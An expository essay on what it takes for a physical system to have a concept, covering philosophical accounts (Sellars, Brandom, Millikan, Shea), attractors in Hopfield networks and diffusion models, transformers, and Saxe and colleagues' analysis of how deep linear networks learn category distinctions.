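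What the parrot lacks is not feeling. A parrot is sentient and a thermostat isn't, but in a discussion of Sellars's theory of observation, Brandom explains that for Sellars's purposes this difference is inessential. (Other philosophers think that concepts do require experience, which is a separate dispute.)

These inferences need not follow from the rules of logic. Someone who knows that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can conclude that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and this inference is good because of the content of "west" and "east". Sellars called such inferences material. Brandom objects to treating them as logical inferences with a hidden premise, such as "if one place is west of another, the second is east of the first". He argues that this credits people with an implicit grasp of logic that explains no more than their ability to tell good material inferences from bad ones.

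He finds an exact criterion in Frege's early work. Two claims have the same conceptual content if and only if substituting one for the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. Frege's example is the sentence "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and its passive version, which makes the Persians the subject. The two sentences have the same conceptual content because whatever follows from either, given the same further premises, follows from the other.

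If Sellars and Brandom are right, no system can have just one concept. Grasping "red" consists partly in knowing how it relates to concepts such as "scarlet" and "coloured", so a system that has "red" must also have some of these related concepts. A system's first concepts would therefore have to form as a group, and a researcher looking for the moment when "red" appeared would have to look at related concepts too.

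It is hard to say which inferences matter. Shea discusses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which a man believes that arthritis can occur in muscles, although it is by definition an inflammation of the joints. He draws a wrong conclusion from "I have arthritis", but he seems to have the concept and to be mistaken about the disease. If he lacked the concept, his doctor could not correct him, because they would be talking about different things. If every inference counted, any change of mind would change the concept. Brandom requires mastery of only some inferences, which avoids this result but leaves open which ones.

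Some concepts do seem to require a few inferences. Susan Carey argues that children who properly grasp division understand that repeatedly dividing a quantity never brings it to zero. It would be odd to credit a child with the concept of division if she thought that halving a cake ten times would use it up.

A physical system can also draw an inference in more than one way. Shea distinguishes retrieving a stored thought, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from being disposed to move straight from "*x* is a whale" to "*x* is a mammal". In the second case the system need not store any sentence about whales, because the inference lies in the transition from one state to another. Researchers who searched a machine only for stored facts would miss it.

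But not every transition is an inference. Suppose someone wires the thermostat to a sign that lights up with the words "wear a coat". Its state for cold now has a further, sensible effect, but the thermostat has no more grasp of cold than before. Adding more wires may not change this. Brandom would say that the wiring causes the sign to light up but gives the thermostat no reason for anything. Those who want a purely causal account have to explain how a sufficiently rich pattern of causes could amount to reasons.

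### Getting it wrong

A concept can be misapplied, so there has to be a standard for what an inner state represents that doesn't depend on everything that actually causes it. For example, a child who sees a dolphin and thinks "fish" has made a mistake, but it is hard to explain why in physical terms. If her state represented whatever causes it, it would represent fish-or-dolphins, because dolphins cause it as well as fish, and she would be right. On that theory, nobody could ever misapply a concept.

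Ruth Millikan looks for the standard in biological function. The heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts' pumping explains why animals have hearts now. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Theories that explain representation through biological function are called teleosemantic. For example, a frog has an inner state that makes it snap at small dark moving things, including pellets flicked past it by an experimenter. The state helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the thing was a fly, so by this reasoning the frog misrepresents the pellet.

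Learning can establish concepts that evolution can't have given anyone, such as the concept of a toaster. As Shea summarises the theory, a concept refers to *X*s because acting on *X*s stabilised a pattern of behaviour, through either natural selection or learning. The child's concept could then be about fish, even if she applies it to dolphins, because dealings with fish established it.

The thermostat can go wrong too. A lamp placed just below it will keep the furnace off in a freezing house. The standard that makes this an error comes from the people who built the device for a purpose. So the possibility of error does not by itself make a state a concept.

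Teleosemantics faces two well-known objections. The first is that a state's function may not settle what it represents. Every time the frog's ancestors ate well, they had caught something that was a fly, and food, and a small dark moving thing, and it isn't obvious which of these the state is about. The second concerns history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact replica of him. The replica has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's theory it has no concepts, although it would talk just as he did. Similarly, suppose two files contain the same weights, but one came from training and the other, by coincidence, from a random number generator. Defenders of the theory accept that the replica has no concepts. Others think such cases show that history can't be essential to having them.

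### Definitions, prototypes, theories and atoms

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several theories of what a concept is made of, and they differ over which of these requirements matter most.

According to the oldest theory, a concept is a definition. Someone with the concept of a bachelor uses the definition both to group unmarried eligible men together and to infer that any bachelor is unmarried, eligible and a man. But few concepts have satisfactory definitions, and experiments do not support the idea that people use definitions to categorise things.

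Eleanor Rosch proposed that people compare things with a prototype, a set of properties that members of a category typically have. This explains why people are slower to categorise atypical members. Others propose that people store particular examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one, and compare new things with them. Both theories deal mainly with how people group things, and have trouble explaining how people combine concepts. A typical pet is a dog or cat, and a typical fish is a salmon or trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. No simple rule produces the third prototype from the first two.

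A theory account holds that a concept must, above all, support inference. Children told about a skunk that comes to look and behave like a cat reliably say that it is still a skunk. They appear to assume that something beneath the surface makes it a skunk. This assumption also makes error possible, since an animal that looks just like a skunk might not be one.

Atomists such as Fodor hold that most concepts have no parts. A concept is more like a word, and a symbol is the concept of a skunk because it is connected to skunks. On this view, a concept must be able to recombine with other concepts and must be connected to the world, but no particular inference or similarity is essential.

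Shea thinks part of this dispute comes from using one word for two things. He keeps "concept" for the representation itself and borrows "conception" from Millikan for the information that comes with it, including prototypes, examples and bits of theory. People draw on different information on different occasions, and no single body of it is enough for all of them. A change in a machine's information about skunks would therefore not show that it had formed a new concept, since it might only have learned more about skunks.

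### Concepts that plug in at both ends

Shea's *Concepts as plug & play devices* starts from the rat's place cells. People have many specialised systems, such as those for seeing, moving, tasting and judging distances, and much of what these systems have learned isn't available as stored facts. In one series of experiments, people had to predict when water would spill from a tipped glass. Those who tried to reason it out usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass could get it right. The information was in their motor system, but they had to run that system to get it.

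On Shea's view, a concept connects these specialised systems to general thinking. It includes a label that can combine with any other label in a thought, as Evans required, and it links that label to the systems. When a thinker forms a thought from several labels, they can run the systems without any current input, much as the rat's brain runs through routes, and combine the results.

Shea describes planning a dinner while standing by the fish stall at a market. He imagines sea bass with squash, dislikes the combination, and imagines fennel instead. He can change one ingredient while leaving the others alone. He also wonders whether the bread stall is too far to walk back to. The plan draws on taste, cooking skills and a mental map of the market, and none of those systems could have produced it without the others.

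This explains how the requirements might fit together in people. The labels let people recombine concepts, and the connections allow each concept to work when the thing is absent. A thinker can draw a conclusion by reasoning with the labels or by running a simulation. Grouping can occur in the labels or in the specialised systems, because people learn some categories through an explicit rule and others through repeated feedback that gradually teaches them which combinations of features belong together. The thermostat has a small specialised system but no labels, while a program that only rearranged words according to rules would have labels but no specialised system connected to them.

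Shea acknowledges a gap in the account. Someone who thinks "dog bites man" imagines the dog differently from someone who thinks "man bites dog". Schemes like Smolensky's record who bites whom, but they deliberately represent the dog the same way in both thoughts, so they don't explain how the simulated dog changes with its role. Shea tentatively suggests that the specialised system for dogs has a dimension for acting versus being acted on, and that the thought shifts the simulated dog along it.

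Shea also counts a representation as a concept only if it can take part in deliberate conscious thought, which he describes as a stipulation that fixes his topic. The two-ended arrangement itself doesn't seem to depend on consciousness, so a machine could in principle have it whether or not the machine was conscious.

### Thirteen operations

The requirements so far describe what a concept does. The next step is to describe this as a physical process over time. The natural mathematics for that is dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, assessed how well this and nine other branches of mathematics suit concepts. The others include probability, logic and geometry, which treats concepts as points or regions in a space.

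Shani began with thirteen operations that researchers on animals, people and AI have all studied, and asked how directly each kind of mathematics expresses them. An operation is native if it corresponds to a standard object or procedure in that mathematics, secondary if the mathematics has relevant tools but the operation isn't central to it, and added if it requires substantial tools from outside that mathematics. Dynamical systems and logic have nearly opposite ratings.

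| Operation | What it involves | Dynamical systems | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Acquiring a concept from experience | Native | Added |
| Revision | Changing a concept that conflicts with evidence | Native | Added |
| Contextualisation | Shifting meaning with the surroundings | Native | Added |
| Categorisation | Putting instances into classes | Secondary | Secondary |
| Communication | Passing a concept to someone else | Secondary | Secondary |
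| Discrimination | Telling apart concepts that are easy to confuse | Secondary | Native |
| Generalisation | Extending a concept to new instances | Secondary | Secondary |
| Grounding | Connecting a concept to something outside the system | Secondary | Added |
| Similarity | Judging how alike two concepts are | Secondary | Added |
| Abstraction | Keeping what instances share and dropping the rest | Added | Native |
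| Analogy | Carrying relations over from one domain to another | Added | Secondary |
| Composition | Building complex concepts from simpler ones | Added | Native |
| Inference | Drawing conclusions from what one already knows | Added | Native |

None of the ten natively supports more than five operations. The dynamical column is encouraging for explaining how a concept forms, since learning and revision are changes over time. But Evans, Sellars and Brandom require composition and inference of a concept, and Shani finds that dynamics alone is not enough for these.

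These ratings are Shani's own judgements, and some are debatable. Shani explains them briefly but gives no reason for the abstraction rating. Many physical systems settle into the same state from different starting points, which seems like abstraction because it discards detail and keeps something in common. A dynamical system can also have abilities rated "added". For example, a calculator's transistors are a dynamical system, and they carry out logic.

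Shani also tested nine of the ten methods on one operation, having each sort the same items into categories and comparing the results with people's. The dynamical method measured how stable each item's representation stayed during a network's training. Its groups agreed with people's on 54 per cent of items, after Shani matched them to the human categories as favourably as possible. Geometry scored 61 per cent and a network of linked facts scored 55. Those two were the only methods rated native for categorisation, and they scored highest among the methods not trained on the human categories. Shani takes this as some support for the ratings, but the support is slim because only one percentage point separates second place from third. The methods also used different data, so Shani declines to rank them.

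The methods' results differed most for "crowbar". Four methods, all using the same lists of numbers to represent words, grouped it with the birds. Those lists were built from pieces of words, and "crowbar" starts with "crow". Nine of its ten nearest neighbours were birds. The state for "crowbar" belonged to a stable group, but because of the word's spelling rather than its meaning.

### What an experiment could settle

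Researchers can test several of these requirements physically. They can check whether a state recurs across varied instances, and whether it responds to the things themselves or to the spelling of their names. They can test recombination by moving the state for a dog from the role of biter to that of bitten and seeing whether later processing changes accordingly. To test independence, they can look for the same state when the thing is absent, then alter that state and see whether the system's plans change. To test inference, they can activate a state for "scarlet" and see whether states for "red" and "coloured" follow while "green" becomes less likely.

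Experimenters can only test for error in part. They can show that dolphins set off a state that mostly responds to fish, and training records may show that fish shaped that state. But they still need a theory such as Millikan's to call the response to dolphins a mistake. Examining the present machine couldn't settle whether its history matters, because the trained file of weights and the identical one produced by accident would give the same result in every test. Brandom's demand for reasons raises a similar problem. An experiment can establish that "scarlet" leads to "red" in a machine, but Brandom and a defender of causal accounts could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the machine had inferred anything.

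## Can a concept be a stable pattern in a physical system?

A marble dropped anywhere in a round bowl comes to rest at the bottom. That resting place is an attractor, a state that a physical system settles into from many nearby starting points. The starting points that lead to it make up its basin of attraction. An attractor groups these starting points in a minimal sense, because the marble ends up in the same place from all of them.

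Some physicists who study neural networks go further and treat a concept as an attractor of the network. On this view, a network forms a concept when a new attractor appears, so the process has a physical before and after. It also suits the mathematics of change, in which Shani considered learning a native operation. Researchers have used this view to develop a theory that predicts how many examples a simple network needs to form a concept.

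### How a Hopfield network settles

Most of this work builds on a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It has *N* units, each set to +1 or −1, like the black and white dots of a picture. A pattern *ξ* is one setting of all the units. To store some patterns, a program sets the coupling between any two units *i* and *j* to

*J*ᵢⱼ = (1/*N*) Σ *ξ*ᵢ*ξ*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over the patterns. Each pattern in which two units have the same value pushes them towards agreeing, and each pattern in which they differ pushes them towards disagreeing. This is a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons which are active together become more strongly connected.

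To retrieve a pattern, someone sets the units to a damaged version of it and lets the network run. Each unit in turn adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the couplings, and takes the sign of the total. If *σ*ᵢ is the present value of unit *i*, the network's energy is

*E* = −½ Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*σ*ᵢ*σ*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different units, counted in both orders. This energy plays the part of height in the bowl. (In a simulation it has nothing to do with how much electricity the computer uses.) No update can raise it, so the network eventually stops at a minimum, where switching any single unit would not lower the energy further.

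Suppose a network of five units stores one pattern, (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1), and starts with the last unit wrong, at −1. The other four units give the last one a total input of 0.8, so it switches to +1. The energy falls from −0.4 to −2, and nothing changes after that.

*Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) explains that the maximum number of unrelated patterns a network can store is proportional to its number of units. Beyond that limit, the minima crowd together and new minima form that don't match any stored pattern. According to *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025), the most common of these "spurious" states are mixtures of an odd number of patterns. In a mixture of three, each unit can take the value that at least two of the patterns give it.

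Spurious states are a nuisance to anyone who wants the stored patterns back, but they can be useful when those patterns are damaged copies of one picture. If each of the three copies has a quarter of its dots wrong at random, the mixture has only about 16 per cent wrong, so it is closer to the lost picture than any of the copies. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) uses the name "prototype states" for attractors that represent many stored patterns but were never presented to the network.

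### A pattern that the network never receives

Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2021), in *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks*, worked out when such states take over. They start with a random pattern, the archetype, and make *M* noisy examples of it. Each value in an example matches the archetype with probability *p* and is flipped otherwise. The quality of the examples is *r* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for perfect copies and 0 for pure noise. A quarter of the values are wrong at *r* = 0.5, and 40 per cent are wrong at *r* = 0.2. The network stores the examples by the Hebbian rule but never receives the archetype. If there are several archetypes, the rule uses no labels to show which examples belong together.

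With few examples, the network stores each one at its own minimum. As the number of examples grows, new minima appear closer to the archetype than to any example, while the examples remain minima for a time. Finally, the examples' basins merge into one around the archetype.

The energy function shows why. For one archetype, it can be written as −(*N*/2) times the sum of the squared overlaps between the network's present state and each example. An overlap is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the network is in the archetype's state, its overlap with each of the *M* examples is about *r*, so in a large network the energy is

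*E*(archetype) = −(*N*/2)*Mr*².

If the network is in the state of one example, its overlap is 1 with that example and about *r*² with each of the others, which gives

*E*(example) = −(*N*/2)[1 + (*M* − 1)*r*⁴].

A stored example therefore starts with a depth of 1 from matching itself, but each further example adds only *r*⁴ to that depth and *r*² to the archetype's. At *r* = 0.5, the depths below zero, in units of *N*/2, are:

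| Examples | Depth at the archetype | Depth at a stored example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 2.19 |

The archetype lies deeper when *Mr*² > 1 + (*M* − 1)*r*⁴, which simplifies to *M* > 1 + 1/*r*². This requires more than 5 examples at *r* = 0.5 and more than 26 at *r* = 0.2.

Agliari and colleagues include an equivalent comparison in their supplement, but they define their main threshold by retrieval. It is the number of examples beyond which the network settles into a state that overlaps more with the archetype than with the examples. They approximate it as (1 + *r*)/*r*, which gives only 3 at *r* = 0.5 and 6 at *r* = 0.2.

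The retrieval threshold is lower because the network can settle on a majority vote of the examples rather than exactly on the archetype. At *r* = 0.2, the majority vote of five examples agrees with the archetype on about 68 per cent of the units and with an average example on about 70 per cent. With seven examples, the figures are about 71 and 67 per cent, a reversal that the formula predicts. The network's state is then closer to the archetype, which it never received, than to the examples, although the archetype still has higher energy than they do.

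Making the archetype stable takes more examples, and more still when the network has many archetypes. For a single archetype at *r* = 0.2, a rough criterion in the supplement gives about 25 examples. With one archetype for every twenty units, the estimate rises to about 59 examples per archetype. When the examples are very blurred, the number needed grows roughly as 1/*r*⁴, so halving the quality *r* multiplies it by about 16.

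### Does the concept appear all at once?

Agliari and colleagues also found a phase transition, but a gradual one, like that of iron, which becomes magnetic by degrees as it cools below its critical temperature. The network's transition depends on *ρ* = *K*/(*NMr*⁴), where *K* is the number of archetypes, and *ρ* falls as examples become more numerous or sharper. Without random noise in the updates, the network's overlap with an archetype is zero while *ρ* is above 2/π (about 0.64) and grows continuously from zero as *ρ* drops below that value.

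This result holds strictly only for infinitely large networks with infinitely many, very blurred examples. It also requires many archetypes, since a single one produces no true transition. Simulations with up to 400 units showed signs of the transition near the predicted value. If the theory is right, a concept starts forming under an exact condition, but there is no single instant at which the network acquires it.

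The number *M* can also stand for time, because the couplings are a sum over examples, and adding examples one by one takes a single network through all the stages. Another strength of the theory is that it measures success by a simple count of matching units, fixed in advance. This avoids the worry that a complicated map, rather than the network, produced the result.

It is less clear whether the network has originated anything. Nobody gives it the archetype or any labels, which is some evidence that it has. But the researchers made every example by blurring an archetype, so they had already done some of the sorting, like the psychologists who showed infants only cats. The new attractor is also close to an average, and few people would say a program has a concept because it can compute an average. At best, the attractor resembles one of Rosch's prototypes, which are hard to combine.

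Agliari and colleagues found the same threshold in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that they trained on examples labelled by archetype. The threshold therefore isn't specific to the Hebbian rule. But we can't use it to tell whether a network found the groups without help, because the labelled and unlabelled versions need the same number of examples.

Later work suggests that a concept can correspond to more than one new attractor. In *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026) changed the rule for setting the couplings to correct for the expected similarity between examples of one archetype. They found three kinds of attractor that resemble the archetype more than any example. One resembles all the examples equally, another resembles one example more than the rest, and the third resembles one example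 less than the rest. Their overlaps with the archetype are so similar that measuring those alone would not distinguish them.

None of the three is the network's lowest-energy state, although in a large network escaping from one would take an enormous amount of time. Benedetti and colleagues also began their simulations at the archetype and let the network relax. This shows that an attractor lies near the archetype, but not how often the network would reach it from an ordinary blurred example. Their rule also requires knowing which examples are related, so it relies on more information than the one Agliari and colleagues used.

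What an attractor represents can also change during learning. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows a network as it repeatedly receives the same six inputs. At an early stage it has two attractors. Later it has four more, two of them spurious, and one of the original pair has come to represent a blend of three inputs. Some attractors disappear with further learning. If each attractor were a concept, the network would be forming and losing concepts almost haphazardly, so a new attractor probably has to last and serve some function before it counts as one.

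### From stored pictures to new ones

Hopfield networks are much simpler than current AI systems, but researchers have found a related sequence in diffusion models, which many image generators use. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes noise repeatedly until a clear image remains. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) treats this process as an attempt to retrieve a memory, with the picture moving downhill towards an energy minimum.

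For an ideal model that has learned its training set exactly, the energy of a picture *x* has the form

*E*(*x*) = −(1/*β*) log Σ exp(−*β*‖*x* − *ξ*‖²),

where the sum runs over the training pictures *ξ*, and ‖*x* − *ξ*‖ is the distance between two pictures. The number *β* grows as the noise is removed. Take two training points on a line, at −1 and 1. When *β* is large there are two minima, one close to each point. When *β* is ½ or less there is only one, at 0, which is neither of the points. The formula can thus produce a spurious state out of just two memories.

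Pham and colleagues trained small models on points from a circle. With two points, the energy minima were the points themselves. With nine, the first new minima appeared, and with a thousand, the low-energy states formed a continuous ring. For unlimited data and very large *β*, the energy is roughly (*R* − 1)², where *R* is the distance from the centre. This energy is equally low all round the circle and depends only on what the points have in common, their distance of 1 from the centre.

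They then trained models on four collections of images, including handwritten digits, clothes and churches, using 38 training-set sizes for each. They sorted the generated pictures by looking for near-duplicates. A picture counted as memorised if it closely matched a training image. It counted as spurious if it matched no training image but turned up repeatedly in the output, since the model evidently had an attractor there. A picture with no near-duplicate among the training images or the other generated pictures counted as generalised. As the training set grew, memorised pictures became rarer and generalised ones more common, with a small peak of spurious pictures in between. One spurious picture showed a shirt with a single sleeve, from a model whose training set had shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none.

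This process begins like the one Agliari and colleagues describe, but it ends differently. Their examples scatter around one archetype, so a single new minimum captures what the examples share. The average of points on a circle lies in the empty middle, away from all of them, so a good model of the circle needs the whole ring. Separate attractors are a temporary stage on the way to it. The ring as a whole still attracts nearby states, so a defender of the proposal could say that the concept is the ring, but would then have to drop the idea that using a concept always means settling into the same state.

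Pham and colleagues describe generalisation as a failure to retrieve stored memories. In line with this, Agliari and colleagues' archetypes emerge only as the network stops storing separate examples, and Pham (2026) reports in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that larger diffusion models need more training data before they begin to generalise, because they can memorise more. But the spurious states may accompany generalisation without causing it. The evidence from a large commercial-scale model is also thin. Pham and colleagues examined hand-picked pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, because a full search for duplicates would have taken too many resources.

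### Dynamics instead of computation

Some philosophers have taken the success of dynamical models as a reason to stop describing minds as computers. In 1998 Tim van Gelder defended what he called the dynamical hypothesis. It combines the nature hypothesis, that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, with the knowledge hypothesis, that we can understand them with the mathematics of such systems. He presented this as an empirical claim that only further research in cognitive science could settle.

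Van Gelder's best-known example was James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine at a constant speed. As the engine speeds up, a spindle turns faster and swings two weighted arms outwards, which partly closes the steam valve. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. In the governor, the speed and the arms continuously affect each other, without any of these separate steps. Van Gelder argued that describing the angle of the arms as a representation of the speed adds nothing to the equations.

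If all thinking worked like this, concepts could not be inner representations, because there would be none. Critics reply that the angle does represent the speed, because it varies with the speed and the valve responds to it. They also point out that digital computers are dynamical systems. A Hopfield network fits both descriptions, since it settles into a low-energy state and, in doing so, calculates something close to a majority vote.

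The attractor proposal can therefore do without van Gelder's more radical conclusion. It needs attractors to represent something, though, and settling alone may not achieve that. (Lerchner distinguishes a system's settling into a state from someone's treating that state as a symbol.)

### Putting attractors together

A network can settle in only one attractor at a time, so it is hard to see how attractors could be the parts of a thought. Suppose a Hopfield network has attractors for "dog", "bites" and "man". A mixture of the three would be the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The network could store each whole thought as a separate attractor, but that would give up the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

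Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, has a partial answer. He starts with a network of about a hundred neurons, whose random connections form loops so that activity can circulate. An input such as a sine wave drives the network through a series of states, which form a cloud in the space of possible states. He summarises the cloud as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with one axis for each independent direction in that space. He then rescales each axis length *s* to

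*s*/(*s* + *α*⁻²),

where *α* is a setting that he calls the aperture. With *α* = 10, a length of 1 becomes 0.99 and a length of 0.001 becomes 0.09. The result is a filter, or conceptor, that lets through the directions the pattern uses and suppresses the others.

Jaeger next adjusts the connections so that the network can reproduce several patterns without any input. Without a conceptor, the network then behaves unpredictably, because nothing selects one pattern over another. Adding a conceptor to the feedback loop makes the network reproduce the corresponding pattern. In one demonstration, it reproduced four patterns accurately, although each closely resembled one of the others.

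A weighted mixture of two conceptors makes the network generate something between their two patterns, and negative weights can take it beyond either. Jaeger also defines versions of "and", "or" and "not" for conceptors and arranges them in hierarchies from general to specific, which shows that a dynamical system can support some operations that look logical. However, these operations only build new classes out of old ones, and a thought about biting also needs roles for who bites and who is bitten. Smolensky's grids record roles, so a network might combine the two methods, but the ability to recombine concepts would then come from the added machinery rather than from the attractors.

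### Attractors without concepts

A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl has an attractor but no concept of the bottom. A pendulum that comes to rest and a hot cup of tea that cools to room temperature also have attractors without having concepts. Requiring the attractor to be new and to result from past events still doesn't exclude enough systems. Rain falling on a hillside gradually cuts a channel, and later rain from all over the slope runs into it. The hill has acquired an attractor through repeated rain without forming a concept.

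The hill makes no further use of the channel. *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks* (Tamosiunaite, Kulvicius and Wörgötter, 2021) calls a cluster of similar things a category, such as an arrangement of colours in which similar shades lie close together. This arrangement doesn't yet determine which shades are red. A "nascent" concept adds a boundary between what is included and what is not. It becomes "consolidated" when it is related to other concepts, as when red is the top light of a traffic light. In the last stage, the system acts on the concept in a way that others, or the system itself, can observe.

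An attractor supplies the boundary, because a starting state either leads to it or doesn't, but it doesn't supply the relations. When the network that Agliari and colleagues studied settles on one archetype, its units stop changing, and there are no consequences for any other archetype. A larger system might use the settled state to draw conclusions or choose an action, and there would then be a much stronger case for saying that it has a concept than for saying that the hill does. But that case would depend mostly on how the system used the state, and a state that didn't settle could perhaps serve as well.

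### One pass through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which run each layer once, in order, and stop after the last layer whether or not the activations have stopped changing. The activations don't settle into a stable state during a single pass, so if concepts had to be such states, the model could not use one during that pass.

Pham describes a mathematical link between attention and associative memory. In newer relatives of the Hopfield network, an update compares the current state with every memory, weights each memory by its similarity, and moves the state to the weighted average. If the similarities to three memories are 4, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so one update lands close to the best match. Attention uses almost the same formula, with the current text's tokens supplying the "memories".

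A network that applied this update repeatedly, with the same memories, would settle into a stable state. A transformer normally applies it once per layer, and the next layer has different weights and works on different vectors. So attention resembles a single step of retrieval, and landing near a stored item after that step doesn't mean the process would stay there.

A defender could look for attractors elsewhere in the system. The loop that feeds each new token back into the model might settle into a recurring pattern over a long run. A chatbot stuck repeating one sentence has arguably reached an attractor, but that attractor is hardly a concept. Training also moves the weights downhill, but if it settles, it settles on a whole network at once. How gradient learning could produce one particular concept is a separate question. The objection also doesn't apply to every language model. Some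 generate text by diffusion, revising it over many steps, and Pham reports that memorisation and generalisation coexist in them.

However, part of the theory has to change to fit an ordinary transformer. The model might represent animals by a similar pattern of activations whenever they come up, and later layers might use that pattern, even though no process keeps the activations in it. Like an attractor, the pattern would group different inputs together, and it could combine with other patterns in the same forward pass.

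## How does learning from examples produce a new concept?

Gradient descent only reduces a loss, so a network can form a concept of an animal only if some regularity in the examples makes that concept useful for reducing the loss. It is hard to follow how a concept forms in a language model, which learns thousands of things at once. But in a much simpler kind of network, we can calculate exactly how learning proceeds, including when the network starts to tell animals from plants.

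### Four living things and seven properties

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that takes in an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. The input *x* is a list of numbers that identifies the item. One layer of weights turns it into hidden activations, *W*₁*x*, and a second layer turns those into predictions, *W*₂*W*₁*x*. The network is called linear because it only multiplies by weights and adds. After each example, gradient descent adjusts both layers to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual properties.

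Their example used a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A version with seven properties looks like this:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into patterns called modes. Each mode divides the items, links that division to certain properties, and has a strength *s*.

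In this table, we can find *s*² by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two with its closest relative and one with each of the other items. The strongest mode treats all four items alike, so we add the counts to get *s*² = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and a strength of √7. Another mode puts the animals on one side and the plants on the other, so we subtract the counts that cross the divide to get *s*² = 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and a strength of √3. The last two modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Each has *s*² = 3 − 2 = 1, and so a strength of 1.

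### When each distinction forms

If the initial weights are very small, each mode grows separately. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the contributions of the two layers to one mode. The network's present strength for that mode is *a* = *w*₁*w*₂, and its remaining error is *s* − *a*. Gradient descent changes each layer in proportion to the error multiplied by the other layer's contribution:

*τ* d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *a*) and *τ* d*w*₂/d*t* = *w*₁(*s* − *a*).

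The constant *τ* sets the pace of learning, and it also absorbs how often the items appear. If the two layers start out equal, it follows that

*τ* d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

While *a* is tiny, it grows very slowly, because its rate of growth depends on its own size. Growth then speeds up, and slows again as *a* approaches *s*. The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. A mode that starts at a small strength *ε* comes within *ε* of its full strength after a time

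*t* = (*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*).

With *ε* = 0.001, the network learns what all four items have in common by about 3.0*τ*, the difference between animals and plants by 4.3*τ*, and the two finer differences by 6.9*τ*. The full curve gives the following picture:

| Time | What all items share | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon | Prediction that salmon fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1*τ* | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
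| 2*τ* | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 3*τ* | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4*τ* | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5*τ* | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |
| 7*τ* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

At 3*τ*, the network has nearly finished separating animals from plants but has made little progress in separating the canary from the salmon. It has therefore formed a group in the limited sense that the hidden activations for the two animals are much more like each other than like those for either plant.

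The last column shows a side effect of the grouping. The network never receives an example of a flying salmon, but as it learns to treat salmon and canaries alike, it starts to predict that salmon fly. It corrects the mistake once it learns to distinguish the two. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with false beliefs that children could not have picked up from experience, such as that worms have bones.

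In a shallow network, which has just one layer of weights, each mode's strength *b* instead obeys *τ* d*b*/d*t* = *s* − *b*, so a mode can grow even from zero strength. By time *τ* every mode has reached about 63 per cent of its full strength, whatever *s* is. The time to come within *ε* of full strength is *τ* ln(*s*/*ε*), which gives 7.9*τ*, 7.5*τ* and 6.9*τ* in our example. If its weights start at zero, the shallow network never predicts that salmon fly.

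Both networks end up making the same predictions, and the shallow one can represent everything the deep one can. But only the deep network passes through a stage at which animals form a group, so we couldn't tell from the finished behaviour whether such a stage had occurred.

### Was the category supplied?

In this example the trainer has almost supplied the category, since all the animals and nothing else have the property "moves". Saxe and colleagues also studied categories that no single property defines. They gave a network 1,000 items with 1,600 possible features and hid three categories in the data. Each category was a set of items in which certain features were more common than elsewhere. The network received no information about which items or features belonged together.

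Suppose a category contains *K*ₒ of the *N*ₒ items and is marked by *K*_f of the *N*_f features. Those features occur in its members with probability *p*, and all other pairings of items and features occur with probability *q*. Whether the network learns the category depends on its coherence:

*C* = [(*p* − *q*)²/(*q*(1 − *q*))] × *K*ₒ*K*_f/√(*N*ₒ*N*_f).

If *C* is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. When *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, the part in square brackets equals 1. A category of 40 items and 40 features then has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it. With 35 items and 35 features, the coherence is 0.97, so the network doesn't learn the category.

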